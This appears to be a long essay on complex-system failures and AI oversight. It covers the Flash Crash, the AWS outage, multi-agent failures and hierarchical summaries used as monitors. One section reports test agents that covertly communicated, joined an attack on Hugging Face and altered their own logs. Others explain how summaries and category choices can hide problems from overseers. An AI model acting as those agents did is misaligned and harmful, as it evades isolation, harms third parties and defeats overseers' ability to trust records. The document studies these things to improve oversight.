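Dulac and colleagues therefore think that aviation supports Perrow's diagnosis. They reject his conclusion that people should give up on the most dangerous systems, because he considered only one way to make them safer, adding backups. Engineers can also simplify a system or remove a hazard. Their objection seems right, although simplifying requires people to give up the better performance of a more complex system.

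### The Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about 36 minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of two US financial regulators, the CFTC and SEC, reconstructs the events.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. In an earlier large sale, the company had also considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time it sold them in 20 minutes, according to the official summary reproduced in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010).

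Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms that use computers to trade very quickly and avoid holding much for long. They soon began to sell what they had bought. This increased the number of trades, and the fund's program reacted by selling faster.

A simple model shows how such a rule can get out of control. Suppose normal volume is *V* contracts a minute and each contract the program sells leads to *m* trades in the next minute, including its own sale. Total volume then settles at *V*/(1 − 0.09*m*). If *m* is 2, volume rises by about a fifth. If *m* is 10, volume rises tenfold, and if *m* is above about 11, volume grows without limit. The program's rule is the same in every case, so whether it is safe depends on how other traders respond.

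By 2:45, the high-frequency traders were mostly passing contracts to each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that they traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings. Buyers were by then offering to take less than 1 percent as many contracts as they had that morning. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, calculate that the price fell 5.1 percent in the 13 minutes before this pause and rose 6.4 percent in the next 23.

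The trouble had already spread to individual shares, partly because some traders had bought the cheap contracts and sold the matching shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 levels.

Someone watching only prices and volume would have seen a falling market with nearly eight times the usual trading per minute. Heavy trading normally means that sellers can easily find buyers, but these figures did not show how few buyers were waiting or how few of their purchases traders wanted to keep. The regulators concluded that high volume is not a reliable sign of available buyers, especially in a volatile market.

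The fund's program followed its instructions. Even with complete trading records, it was not easy to agree on the cause of the crash. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said that its controls had "operated as designed" and that the fund's sale was only 1.3 percent of the day's volume. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. In 2015, US authorities accused a British trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to it with large orders that he intended to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty.

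### The AWS outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. Many of its services in Northern Virginia failed during an outage that began late in the evening of October 19, 2025, Pacific time, and lasted about 14 and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on.

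Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its address in a directory. One program writes plans for updating the directory, and three independent copies of another program, called Enactors, carry them out. AWS used three copies so that updates could continue if one failed. That night, they interacted in an unlikely way:

1. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use, then experienced unusual delays.
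2. A second Enactor carried out a much newer plan and started deleting old ones.
3. The first Enactor relied on its outdated check and replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted that old plan, which removed every address for DynamoDB.

The Enactors could not repair the damage themselves, so engineers had to do it by hand. They found the problem within 50 minutes and had restored the directory by 2:25 a.m., less than a fifth of the way through the outage.

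The system that manages AWS's physical servers also depended on DynamoDB, and it had lost track of many of the servers. When it tried to register them all again, the attempts expired before it could finish, and each new attempt added to the backlog. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually fixed the problem by limiting incoming work and restarting some of the machines.

New servers then started without working network connections because another system had fallen behind. Working machines failed automatic health checks, so AWS's software took them out of service. At 9:36 a.m., engineers restored the lost capacity by turning off this automatic response.

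The high-level view was misleading in two places. The first Enactor checked that its plan was up to date, but the plan was out of date by the time the Enactor acted. The health checks indicated that machines were broken when the problem was a delay elsewhere. AWS's engineers still traced the original fault quickly because they understood the levels below and could inspect them. Servers already running kept working because they didn't need DynamoDB to continue.

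The outage illustrates Perrow's concern about backups. A single Enactor could not have been overtaken by another, but its failure would have stopped all updates. Formal methods can help with faults of this kind if engineers model the timing. In 2015, Amazon engineers reported that such a method had found a bug in DynamoDB that appeared only after 35 steps. But checking one part of a service does not protect the others.

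### When separate agents are not separate

In both of these cases, people had at least planned for the parts to interact. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing communicated with each other although the company had intended to keep them apart, and many joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged roughly 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. The research organization METR published an independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

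It was therefore wrong to describe the test as 1,200 separate agents. That many agents can form 719,400 pairs, and the test was designed on the assumption that no pair would communicate. Even Cotra (2026), an investigator, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had wrongly expected to find a few agents that broke out separately, or several that came from one original agent.

Communication changes the risk as well as the number of interactions. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way around a restriction. If they are isolated, about one will succeed on average. If they share what they find, there is a 70 percent chance that all 1,200 can get around it, because only one of them has to find a way. An overseer who tested agents one at a time could not measure this difference.

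The agents also found ways to alter records of their own activity. Overseers can rely on complete logs only if the agents can't change them.

### Experiments with teams of agents

Teams of AI agents also fail at the boundaries between agents, even when no agent is trying to evade control. Mert Cemri and colleagues (2025) examined seven systems for running such teams on more than 200 tasks and, according to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), identified 14 kinds of failure from the agents' records. In one breakdown, about 42 percent of failures came from the specification, such as unclear roles, and about 37 percent from poor coordination, such as conflicting assumptions. The rest involved inadequate checks or stopping at the wrong time.

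Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough if the organization was flawed, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). They studied much weaker models than today's, so the percentages may have changed. But some of the failures do not depend on ability. If an agent sees the same record whether or not a colleague has already paid a refund, it will sometimes pay twice or not at all.

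*Global Coherence* (2026) gives an exact condition for failures like this, in which each agent acts correctly on what it knows and the team is still wrong. The predicted failures occurred in its experiments. Changing how the models reasoned did not remove them, but they disappeared when some part of the system became responsible for keeping the missing information.

Yubin Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, using the same tools and computing budgets. On financial analysis that agents could divide into parallel parts, teams with a central coordinator did about 81 percent better than a single agent. On planning tasks where each step depended on the previous ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. Errors also spread much further when no coordinator checked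 the agents' work. This fits Simon's account, since the teams did well when the work had few connections between its parts.

Other comparisons are less favorable to teams. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites research in which single agents with the same tools and information often matched or beat teams at much lower cost. Better results from a team can also come with new risks. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) found that teams pursuing business goals were more effective than individual agents but less aligned.

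It is still unclear how common each kind of failure is in practice. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) relied partly on AI to label its records and makes claims only about which failures occur. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined only conversations that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same mistakes are harmless. It also warns that superficial monitoring could make an unreliable system look trustworthy.

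### What the remedies cost

Google DeepMind researcher Amir Yazdanbakhsh writes on the blog of SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, that abstractions for AI systems should stop errors from spreading, the way firebreaks stop fires. Engineers have several ways to do this, but some only limit the damage.

During the Flash Crash, a circuit breaker paused trading for five seconds. This worked because it gave buyers time to return, though nobody could have understood the crash in that time. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more such short pauses, followed by an orderly reopening.

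Breakers can also backfire. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a fall of 7 percent. On the rule's fourth day, trading ended within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the rule that evening. One explanation is that investors hurried to sell before the rule closed the market. The AWS health checks caused a different problem by taking working machines out of service. AWS then planned to limit how much capacity this safeguard can remove.

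Rate limits slow the spread of a problem and give people time to investigate it, but they also slow legitimate work. AWS refused some customLers' requests during its recovery because engineers were limiting the load. If the mutual fund had sold its contracts over five hours, it would probably have disturbed the market less, but it would have been exposed to falling prices for 15 times as long.

Looser coupling helps understanding more, because it removes interactions that the high-level description leaves out. If a company gives each service its own database, an overseer can ignore the other services when one database fails. The company then has to pay for spare capacity and accept that the databases will sometimes hold conflicting data. AWS customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still use those copies during the outage, but updates to and from Northern Virginia were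 delayed. InfoQ (2025) reports that the outage renewed a debate about whether such arrangements are worthwhile.

Overseers can also reduce the number of permitted channels. If 40 agents may communicate only through a coordinator, there are 40 channels to watch instead of 780. But the coordinator can become a bottleneck, and its failure affects every agent. Cutting channels can deprive agents of information they need, which is how the failures in *Global Coherence* arise. The company has to decide which information the agents must share before it decides which channels to close.

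A limit on channels helps only if agents can't get around it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it would isolate its agents more strictly, invest in monitoring and pause some activity when it could not quickly explain a security alert, according to TechCentral.ie. Overseers could test such isolation by placing a harmless, unique phrase in one agent's files and searching for it in all the other agents' work. Finding it there would show that a hidden channel exists, but not finding it wouldn't prove the agents are isolated, because they may have had no reason to repeat it.

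## Summaries of summaries written by AI

A company that logs everything its agents do soon has more text than its staff can read. AI can summarize the logs, then summarize the summaries if they are still too long. This produces a tree of summaries like the one a chain of managers creates, except that a single model may write every report, and the company can cheaply have any report written again.

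### How a model summarized whole novels

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, built an early tree of this kind at OpenAI. They used a version of GPT-3 that could read only about 1,500 words at a time, far less than a novel. The procedure had four steps:

1. A simple program cuts the book into short passages.
2. The model summarizes each passage, with the summaries of earlier passages in view as far as they fit.
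3. The program joins about ten to thirteen of these summaries, and the model summarizes them together.
4. The program and the model repeat the third step until one summary covers the whole book.

Each step shortened the text by a factor of about five to ten. At a factor of seven, a 100,000-word novel shrinks to about 14,000 words, then 2,000, then fewer than 300.

The tree also made the model affordable to train, because a person could judge a single step after reading a few pages instead of a whole novel. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting examples for whole books directly would have cost over 50 times as much per example. However, their raters compared each summary only with the text directly below it, so a summary that repeated an error from a lower one still counted as accurate.

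For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries received a 6, and just over 15 percent received a 5. On average, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones. The whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries from any individual step, because they contained the errors from every level. Small errors can also add up to a large one in causal models, as two did in Rischel and Weichwald's air conditioner example.

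Sometimes the model kept a minor detail through every step and dropped a major one. One version of the model summarized Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* in eight sentences. Two of the sentences were about a woman named Laura who had breast cancer, and none mentioned his health-care law.

### Monitoring how people use Claude

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Its use was hard to monitor because an action that looks harmless may be part of something harmful. A user who asks Claude to click a button could be testing a website or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes Anthropic's solution.

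Claude first condenses each interaction, which can be as long as a book, into a few hundred words or less. This interaction summary covers what the user wanted and what happened as a result. Because these summaries are short, the model can read hundreds of them together and write a usage summary, typically about one user. The usage summary describes the kinds of activity, rates the possible harm, and cites representative interactions so a person can look them up.

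Anthropic's staff compared a sample of interaction summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate enough, and 98 percent complete enough, to decide whether the use was harmful. Both figures include summaries with minor faults.

The other 4 percent matter more when a reviewer is looking for something that appears in few interactions. If a user has 300 interactions, about 12 will have summaries that are not accurate enough. A click farm would still be obvious from the other 288. But an attempt to buy ingredients for explosives might appear in only one interaction, and if its summary is wrong, the usage summary will probably miss the attempt. The system did flag some attempts of this kind, although its instructions did not specifically list them.

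Usage summaries contain more abstract inferences, so Sumers and colleagues found them harder to evaluate. For example, no single interaction shows that someone is running a click farm. When a reviewer agreed that a usage summary suggested a violation, they read the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. Sumers and colleagues call the summaries highly reliable in practice, but they don't give a figure comparable to the 96 percent. Their check also started with summaries that looked suspicious, so it could miss a click farm that the model had described as website testing.

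Users may also try to deceive the summarizer. Anthropic did not publish its exact instructions to the model, to make such attacks harder.

### What a tree loses by construction

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but Wu and colleagues' model saw only the passage and a few earlier summaries. It wrote that the character was asked for "her hand in marriage". The novel is about marriage, so a reader of the higher summaries would have no reason to doubt that claim.

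Other details seem unimportant until later. In a mystery, a remark in chapter 2 may turn out in chapter 30 to identify the murderer, but a model that summarizes chapter 2 before it reaches the ending may leave the remark out. Similarly, suppose a factory's maintenance log records a new supplier of seals in March, and the seals start to fail in October. The March summary probably left out the change of supplier, because nobody had a reason to care about it at the time.

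A theme can also be spread too thinly to appear in any one summary. Wu and colleagues give the example of small hints of growing love or resentment, each too minor for a chapter summary, that together form a major theme of the book.

The same can happen with money. Suppose 100 departments each report their ten most expensive problems. Each department has ten problems of its own that cost more than $10,000 apiece, and each also loses $9,000 because of the same confusing billing form. The form costs the company $900,000 but appears in none of the reports. The director could ask every department what the form costs and add up the answers, but she would first have to suspect that the form was a problem.

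Wu and colleagues also measured how much information can be lost in a single level of summarizing. They had another model answer questions about books and film scripts from summaries of them. Its answers scored 21.0 for overlap with the correct answers when it used the summaries just below the top of the tree, and 18.5 when it used only the top summary.

### Evidence on whether trees add errors

Today's models can read a whole novel at once, so researchers can compare a tree of summaries with a summary written in one step. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, using five collections of texts, including news stories and scientific papers. For each task, the model summarized five or ten documents or sections, either by reading them all together or by summarizing each separately and then merging the summaries.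 The merged summaries were less faithful in all five collections, meaning that the source supported less of what they said.

An automatic checker made these judgments because paying people to check long summaries is expensive. When Wan and colleagues compared the checker with human judgments, it scored about 63 percent on a measure where guessing scores 50. Reading everything together also had a drawback, as the models' summaries tended to be less faithful to documents in the middle than to those at the beginning or end.

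Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, found a case where merging summaries helped. They had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, write long summaries of Wikipedia articles. When it wrote a summary in one step, the last fifth scored about 10 points lower than the rest on a 100-point faithfulness scale. Summarizing parts of the article separately and then merging those summaries reduced the gap to 2 points.

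The length of the summaries may explain the different results. Yang and colleagues' summaries were around 1,500 words long, while most of Wan and colleagues' were about 200. A model that writes a long text in one go may attend increasingly to its own words and less to the source, and working in parts limits this. The two experiments also used different models, so length may not be the whole explanation. An overseer usually wants a short summary of a lot of material, which is closer to the case where merging did harm.

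In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025), Ou and Lapata tried to make trees of summaries more accurate by returning to the source at every step. They used Llama 3.1 to summarize 194 novels and 151 sets of court documents, each too long for most models to read at once. In the most successful version, a separate program selected key sentences from the source, and the model used them as evidence when merging the summaries.

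In a manual check of the claims about one novel, 72.7 percent were correct with the extra evidence, compared with 59.1 percent for ordinary merging. These percentages would fit summaries of only 22 claims each, so the difference could be just three claims. Across all the novels, a score for agreement with expert summaries rose more modestly, from 42.2 to 45.6.

Ou and Lapata also tried replacing the intermediate summaries with passages from the source. Only 48.8 percent of the resulting claims about the same novel were correct, even though a quotation can't misstate the text. The summaries also tended to dwell on casual conversations and descriptions of scenes rather than more important events. Even so, this version scored higher than ordinary merging on two automatic measures that compare a summary with its source. A company that relied on such measures could choose the worse summaries.

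### Dropped qualifiers

A summary can also mislead by leaving out a few words of caution. "The drug reduced pain in most of the patients in this trial" may become "the drug reduces pain". Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for such changes in 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped the numbers or limits on who it applied to, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

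Three of the models (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B) broadened the conclusions in 26 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and how many of their summaries, had a broad conclusion.

| Text | With a simple request | When told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
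| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

When Peters and Chin-Yee asked models to be accurate, most of the models they tested became more likely to draw conclusions broader than the source's. They also compared models' summaries of medical articles with experts' summaries, and the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models. Other evidence may have justified some of the broader conclusions, but Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether it did. Even so, someone who asks for a summary of a report expects to learn what that report found.

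In a tree of summaries, a qualifier dropped at the lowest level is unlikely to return, because the models that write the higher reports never see the original. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that models may drop qualifiers because they treat sweeping claims as more credible than they should.

Researchers have also tested newer models, but mostly on single summaries rather than trees of summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi models on five datasets. For all five models, human judges gave the model and human summaries significantly different scores for informativeness and faithfulness, but most differences in conciseness were not significant. The models also made factual errors when they wrote abstracts for the paper itself, which they could not have seen in training.

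*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested 19 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, by asking for one-sentence summaries. It argues that the training that makes models behave well can also cause them to depart from a document without saying so. If this is right, a more capable model will not necessarily summarize more faithfully.

### Citations as a way back to the source

Wu and colleagues point out that a person can trace an isolated fact in the top summary down through the tree to the original text. Citations make this quicker because the reader can go straight to the right passage.

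But a citation only shows readers where to check a claim. *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) trained models to mark their evidence before summarizing it, and reports a case where a summary attributed an opinion to judges that was not in the source. Following the link would reveal the error, but a reader who only sees that there is a link may trust the claim more than it deserves. Models also don't always choose good citations. When Ou and Lapata used the model's own citations to select supporting passages, the results were worse than with their other two methods.

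Citations are even less useful for finding omissions. Suppose a user has 300 interactions with an AI system, and 20 of them are part of a fraud. The usage summary describes only the other 280 and cites five of them, all correctly. A reviewer who follows every citation will find nothing wrong. If the reviewer also reads 30 randomly chosen interactions, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one will be part of the fraud. Anthropic's reviewers therefore had good reason to read a random sample as well as the cited interactions.

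### How many reports to check

The million-part system described earlier, with a span of ten, needs 111,111 reports. Suppose one in 1,000 is wrong, about 111 in total, and a person checks randomly chosen reports against the original records.

| Reports checked | Chance of finding at least one error | Errors found on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 3 |
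| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 10 |

The chance of finding no error in *n* checks is about 0.999^*n*, so 3,000 checks give about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. At 15 minutes each, they would take one person about four and a half months. A person who recognizes only half of the errors they see would need about 6,000 checks for the same chance.

After 3,000 checks, about 108 errors would probably remain undetected. To have a 95 percent chance of finding every error, the person could leave only about 50 reports unread. Random checks are better for estimating how common errors are than for finding them all. If 3,000 checks find none, the error rate is probably below one in 1,000, but up to about 111 reports could still be wrong.

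Targeted checks can find errors much faster than random ones. Suppose one in 1,000 reports is wrong, and an automated monitor flags 1 percent of all reports, including half of the wrong ones. About one in 20 flagged reports is then wrong, so a person needs to check only about 60 of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding an error. But this works only if the monitor flags the right reports, which a copy of the model that wrote them may not do, so some random checks are still necessary.

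Overseers can also have the model rewrite a report and check what changes. Wu and colleagues found that splitting a book into passages at different points significantly changed its summary. A claim that appears in only one version deserves a closer look. This method would miss a mistake that the model makes every time.

A reviewer could also concentrate on the reports that cover the most parts. The top three levels of this tree contain only 111 reports, each covering at least 10,000 parts. In a few days, one person could compare each of these with the reports directly below it, but would miss errors from further down. A small fault at the bottom can also be more dangerous than a large one near the top.

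### What better models can and cannot fix

Better models can correct many of these errors. A model that reads the whole chapter can tell a dance from a proposal. Dropped qualifiers also seem avoidable, since summaries by Claude 2, an older model, were about as likely as the original abstracts to have broad conclusions. But Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

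A model that can read all 100 departments' records together might also notice the billing form, which went unnoticed because each report's contents were chosen separately. But models can only read a limited amount at once, so a company with tens of thousands of agents will probably still need to summarize their records in stages.

Any model that compresses varied information enough will lose some of it. If ten machines each pass or fail an inspection, there are 1,024 possible combinations of results. A summary limited to three yes-or-no answers has only eight possible versions, so each version must stand for 128 combinations on average. A better model can choose more useful questions to answer, such as whether any machine failed, but it can't convey all ten results unless they follow a pattern, for example if all the machines in one building always pass or fail together.

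How much a summary loses therefore depends on what its readers will want to know. *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (2026) proposes measuring this loss with questions. It uses 300 passages of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words) and more than 2,500 multiple-choice questions, and reports separate results for broad and detailed questions. A company could test its own summary tree this way, with questions its managers have asked.

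Such a test can't include questions that nobody has thought of yet. When the seals fail in October, even a perfect summary from March may not name the supplier, because nobody could have known then that the supplier would matter. AI can summarize the original log again in minutes with the new question in mind, but only if the company has kept the log.

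## Who draws the boundaries when AI designs or describes the system

Whoever writes a summary has to guess which details its readers will need. In an AI-run company, an AI system may make that guess and may also decide how to divide up the work.

An AI that designs a warehouse's software can put billing and shipping into one module or two, which affects how far a fault spreads and how much code a programmer has to read to fix it. An AI that describes the warehouse to its owner chooses categories such as "delayed orders" or "satisfied customers", but this choice doesn't change how the software runs.

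An AI could describe well-organized software in misleading categories, or describe tangled code as if it were neatly divided into five parts. Programmers can recognize badly divided software from the code, for example by counting the modules that a likely change would affect, as Parnas did. Badly chosen categories in a description leave no such evidence, and every statement in the description may be true.

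### Eight states of a factory

Suppose we describe a factory by whether demand is high, whether costs are low, and whether the safety margin is wide. These three facts are independent, and each is as likely to be true as false, so the factory has eight equally likely states. Profit depends on demand and costs. If the margin is narrow, the next power cut will cause an accident.

| Demand | Costs | Safety margin | Profit | Accident in the next power cut |
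|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Wide | $3 million | No |
| High | Low | Narrow | $3 million | Yes |
| High | High | Wide | $1 million | No |
| High | High | Narrow | $1 million | Yes |
| Low | Low | Wide | –$1 million | No |
| Low | Low | Narrow | –$1 million | Yes |
| Low | High | Wide | –$2 million | No |
| Low | High | Narrow | –$2 million | Yes |

The owner receives a report with room for only two facts. If it covers demand and costs, she can predict the profit perfectly. But she learns nothing about accidents, which have an even chance of happening whatever the demand and costs are.

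In general, someone chooses a summary *Z* of a system *X* to keep information about a target *Y*. The information *Z* gives about *Y* is H(*Y*) − H(*Y*|*Z*), where H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about *Y* before reading the summary and H(*Y*|*Z*) is the uncertainty left afterwards. Both are measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The factory's profit has four equally likely values, so it has two bits of uncertainty, and the accident has one.

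| Facts in the report | Information about profit | Information about accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Demand and costs | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Demand and safety margin | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Costs and safety margin | 1 bit | 1 bit |

All three reports are accurate and equally short. Whoever picks *Y* decides what disappears.

Once someone has picked the target to predict, finding the shortest adequate summary is a technical problem. Rosas and colleagues prove that grouping all the states that lead to the same forecast for a target gives the coarsest description with full predictive power over it. In the factory, grouping by profit gives four pairs, each with one safe state and one dangerous one, so an AI that did this perfectly would remove every sign of the danger.

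The owner also has to choose how precise the target should be. If she only needs to know whether the factory makes money, demand alone is enough in this example. That leaves room in the report for the safety margin, which can give her a reliable warning of accidents.

Facts about real systems are rarely independent. Suppose the margin is narrow in 80% of cases where costs are low, and wide in 80% of cases where costs are high. A report on costs then gives 0.28 bits of information about accidents. The owner can use that information only if she knows about the connection between costs and the margin, and the connection will disappear if an AI finds a way to cut costs without changing the margin.

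### The watchmakers and the limits of an agent's memory

AI systems may divide their work in ways that suit people because both face some of the same difficulties. In Simon's parable, the watchmakers Hora and Tempus both make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. Hora builds the stable units of ten described earlier. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the phone.

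Simon assumed one call per hundred parts and estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. An exact calculation gives about 2,000. If *p* is the chance of a call during each attempt to add a part, an assembly of *n* parts takes ((1 − *p*)^(−*n*) − 1)/*p* attempts on average. Tempus has one assembly of 1,000 parts, and Hora has 111 assemblies of ten.

| Chance of a call per part | Attempts per watch, Tempus | Attempts per watch, Hora |
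|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,110 |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 |
| 1% | 2.3 million | 1,174 |

If nobody phones, Tempus is slightly faster, because he doesn't have to join the units. Hora's method is better only if calls come more often than about once in 4,800 parts. Simon applied the parable to evolution. He warned readers not to take the number seriously, although he thought his assumptions understated the advantage of stable units.

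AI agents are also interrupted when a task outgrows their context, the amount of text a model can read at once. The agent then has to continue from its notes, or a fresh copy has to start from the files. A finished and tested module survives this, but a half-finished change to forty files may not. An agent therefore has a practical reason to build modules with clear interfaces, even if no person will ever read them.

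But those modules may be too large for people. Suppose a model can read a million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) at once, and a line of code takes ten. A module of 50,000 lines would then take up half of that limit. A programmer who reads 300 lines an hour would need about a month of full-time work to read the same module. An agent's limited memory is a reason to expect it to divide a system into modules, but not necessarily into ones that suit a person, and the limit matters less as models learn to handle longer texts.

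### Would an AI choose familiar categories?

The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a more general reason for optimism. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, divided it into three claims in 2021. The first is that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far from the system fits into a summary much smaller than a full description of it. The second is that people's everyday concepts are such summaries. The third is that many different kinds of learners arrive at roughly the same summaries.

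The building with well-insulated rooms shows why this could be true. The room averages would be useful to any person or machine trying to predict its temperature.

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts can be accurately predicted from the activity inside its network. A method that did not start from human labels also found several factors that people could interpret, which eases the concern that researchers who search for human concepts may just find what they are looking for.

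Chess is a favorable case, because AlphaZero and human players have the same board, rules and goal. In a broader comparison in 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT tested whether models trained on images and models trained on text treat the same items as similar, using pictures for the first and captions for the second. The match improved as the language models became more capable, but the best score was only about 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers left open whether this counts as strong agreement.

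Even if the hypothesis is true, the shared categories may leave out what an overseer needs. The factory's narrow safety margin affects almost nothing outside the factory until there is an accident. A system that learned its categories from years without an accident might have no category for the margin.

### Designs that nobody had to read

An AI that selects designs only for performance may produce ones without any boundaries that people recognize. In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described a circuit he had designed by artificial evolution. A program tested circuits on a reconfigurable chip, kept those that best told two tones apart, and varied them over thousands of generations.

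The final circuit told the tones apart using about a third of the 100 available cells. Some of these cells had no wired path to the output, but the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. They seemed to influence the others through physical effects that designers normally exclude. The circuit also worked less well in another part of the same chip. The usual contract for a gate, which treats voltages as ones and zeros, did not help explain this behavior.

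AI systems that write software have an advantage because programming languages already provide functions, files and interfaces. But an agent that has to make a program faster may still do so by merging modules, since information hiding can slow a program down, as Parnas recognized.

People can also change what the search rewards. In 2013, Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson evolved simulated networks to recognize patterns on the left and right sides of an artificial eye. When the search rewarded only performance, the networks mostly became tangled. When it also penalized connections, they became much more modular. A company could similarly penalize its agents for every dependency between modules, though the software would sometimes be slower.

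### When the reporter has an interest

The choice of categories can hide a problem even if every figure is correct. Suppose a company asks an agent to list every problem that spoils more than 20 orders a month, and a faulty scanner spoils 60 that month, ten for each of six products. The scanner appears on the list if the agent groups the spoiled orders by cause, but if it groups them by product, no group contains more than ten and the list is empty.

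An agent can do this without intending to. If its training rewards short lists of problems, it may learn to use the categories that produce them. Checking each statement against the records, as Anthropic did for its AI-written summaries, would not reveal anything wrong.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People may also have no name for the category that is most useful to an AI. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could learn such concepts from AlphaZero.

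AlphaZero's network converts a chess position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues looked for a weighted sum of these numbers that was higher along the line of play AlphaZero preferred than along lines it rejected. If **v** is the list of weights, and **z**⁺ and **z**⁻ are the numbers for the preferred and rejected lines, then **v**·**z**⁺ must be at least as large as **v**·**z**⁻ at every step compared. They searched for the simplest weights that met this condition and treated each result as a possible concept.

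They then tried to teach each candidate to another AI that did not know it, using example positions, and discarded the 97.6 percent that failed this test. They removed 27.1 percent of the rest because the same information was present in human games, which left about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

A later version of the study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), gives an example in which White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened king. Most players would continue the attack with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as maneuvering pieces across the whole board, and warn that such labels oversimplify.

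Four of the world's best grandmasters each worked on 36 to 48 puzzles. They solved puzzles on their own, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new puzzles that used the same concepts. Their scores rose by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points.

These are encouraging results from a very small experiment. With so few puzzles, a gain of 6 points amounts to one or two more correct answers. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice, and a player could learn to predict those choices without understanding the reasons for them.

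The experiment also provides little evidence about how many machine concepts people could learn. Many of the discarded candidates may have been meaningless, but others may have been real concepts that were hard to teach. The ones that were kept often combined familiar chess ideas in unfamiliar ways, so the four grandmasters could build on what they already knew. An AI-run purchasing department might use concepts that are further from anything its owner knows, and the owner will probably be less expert in purchasing than the grandmasters were in chess.

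### No single list of features

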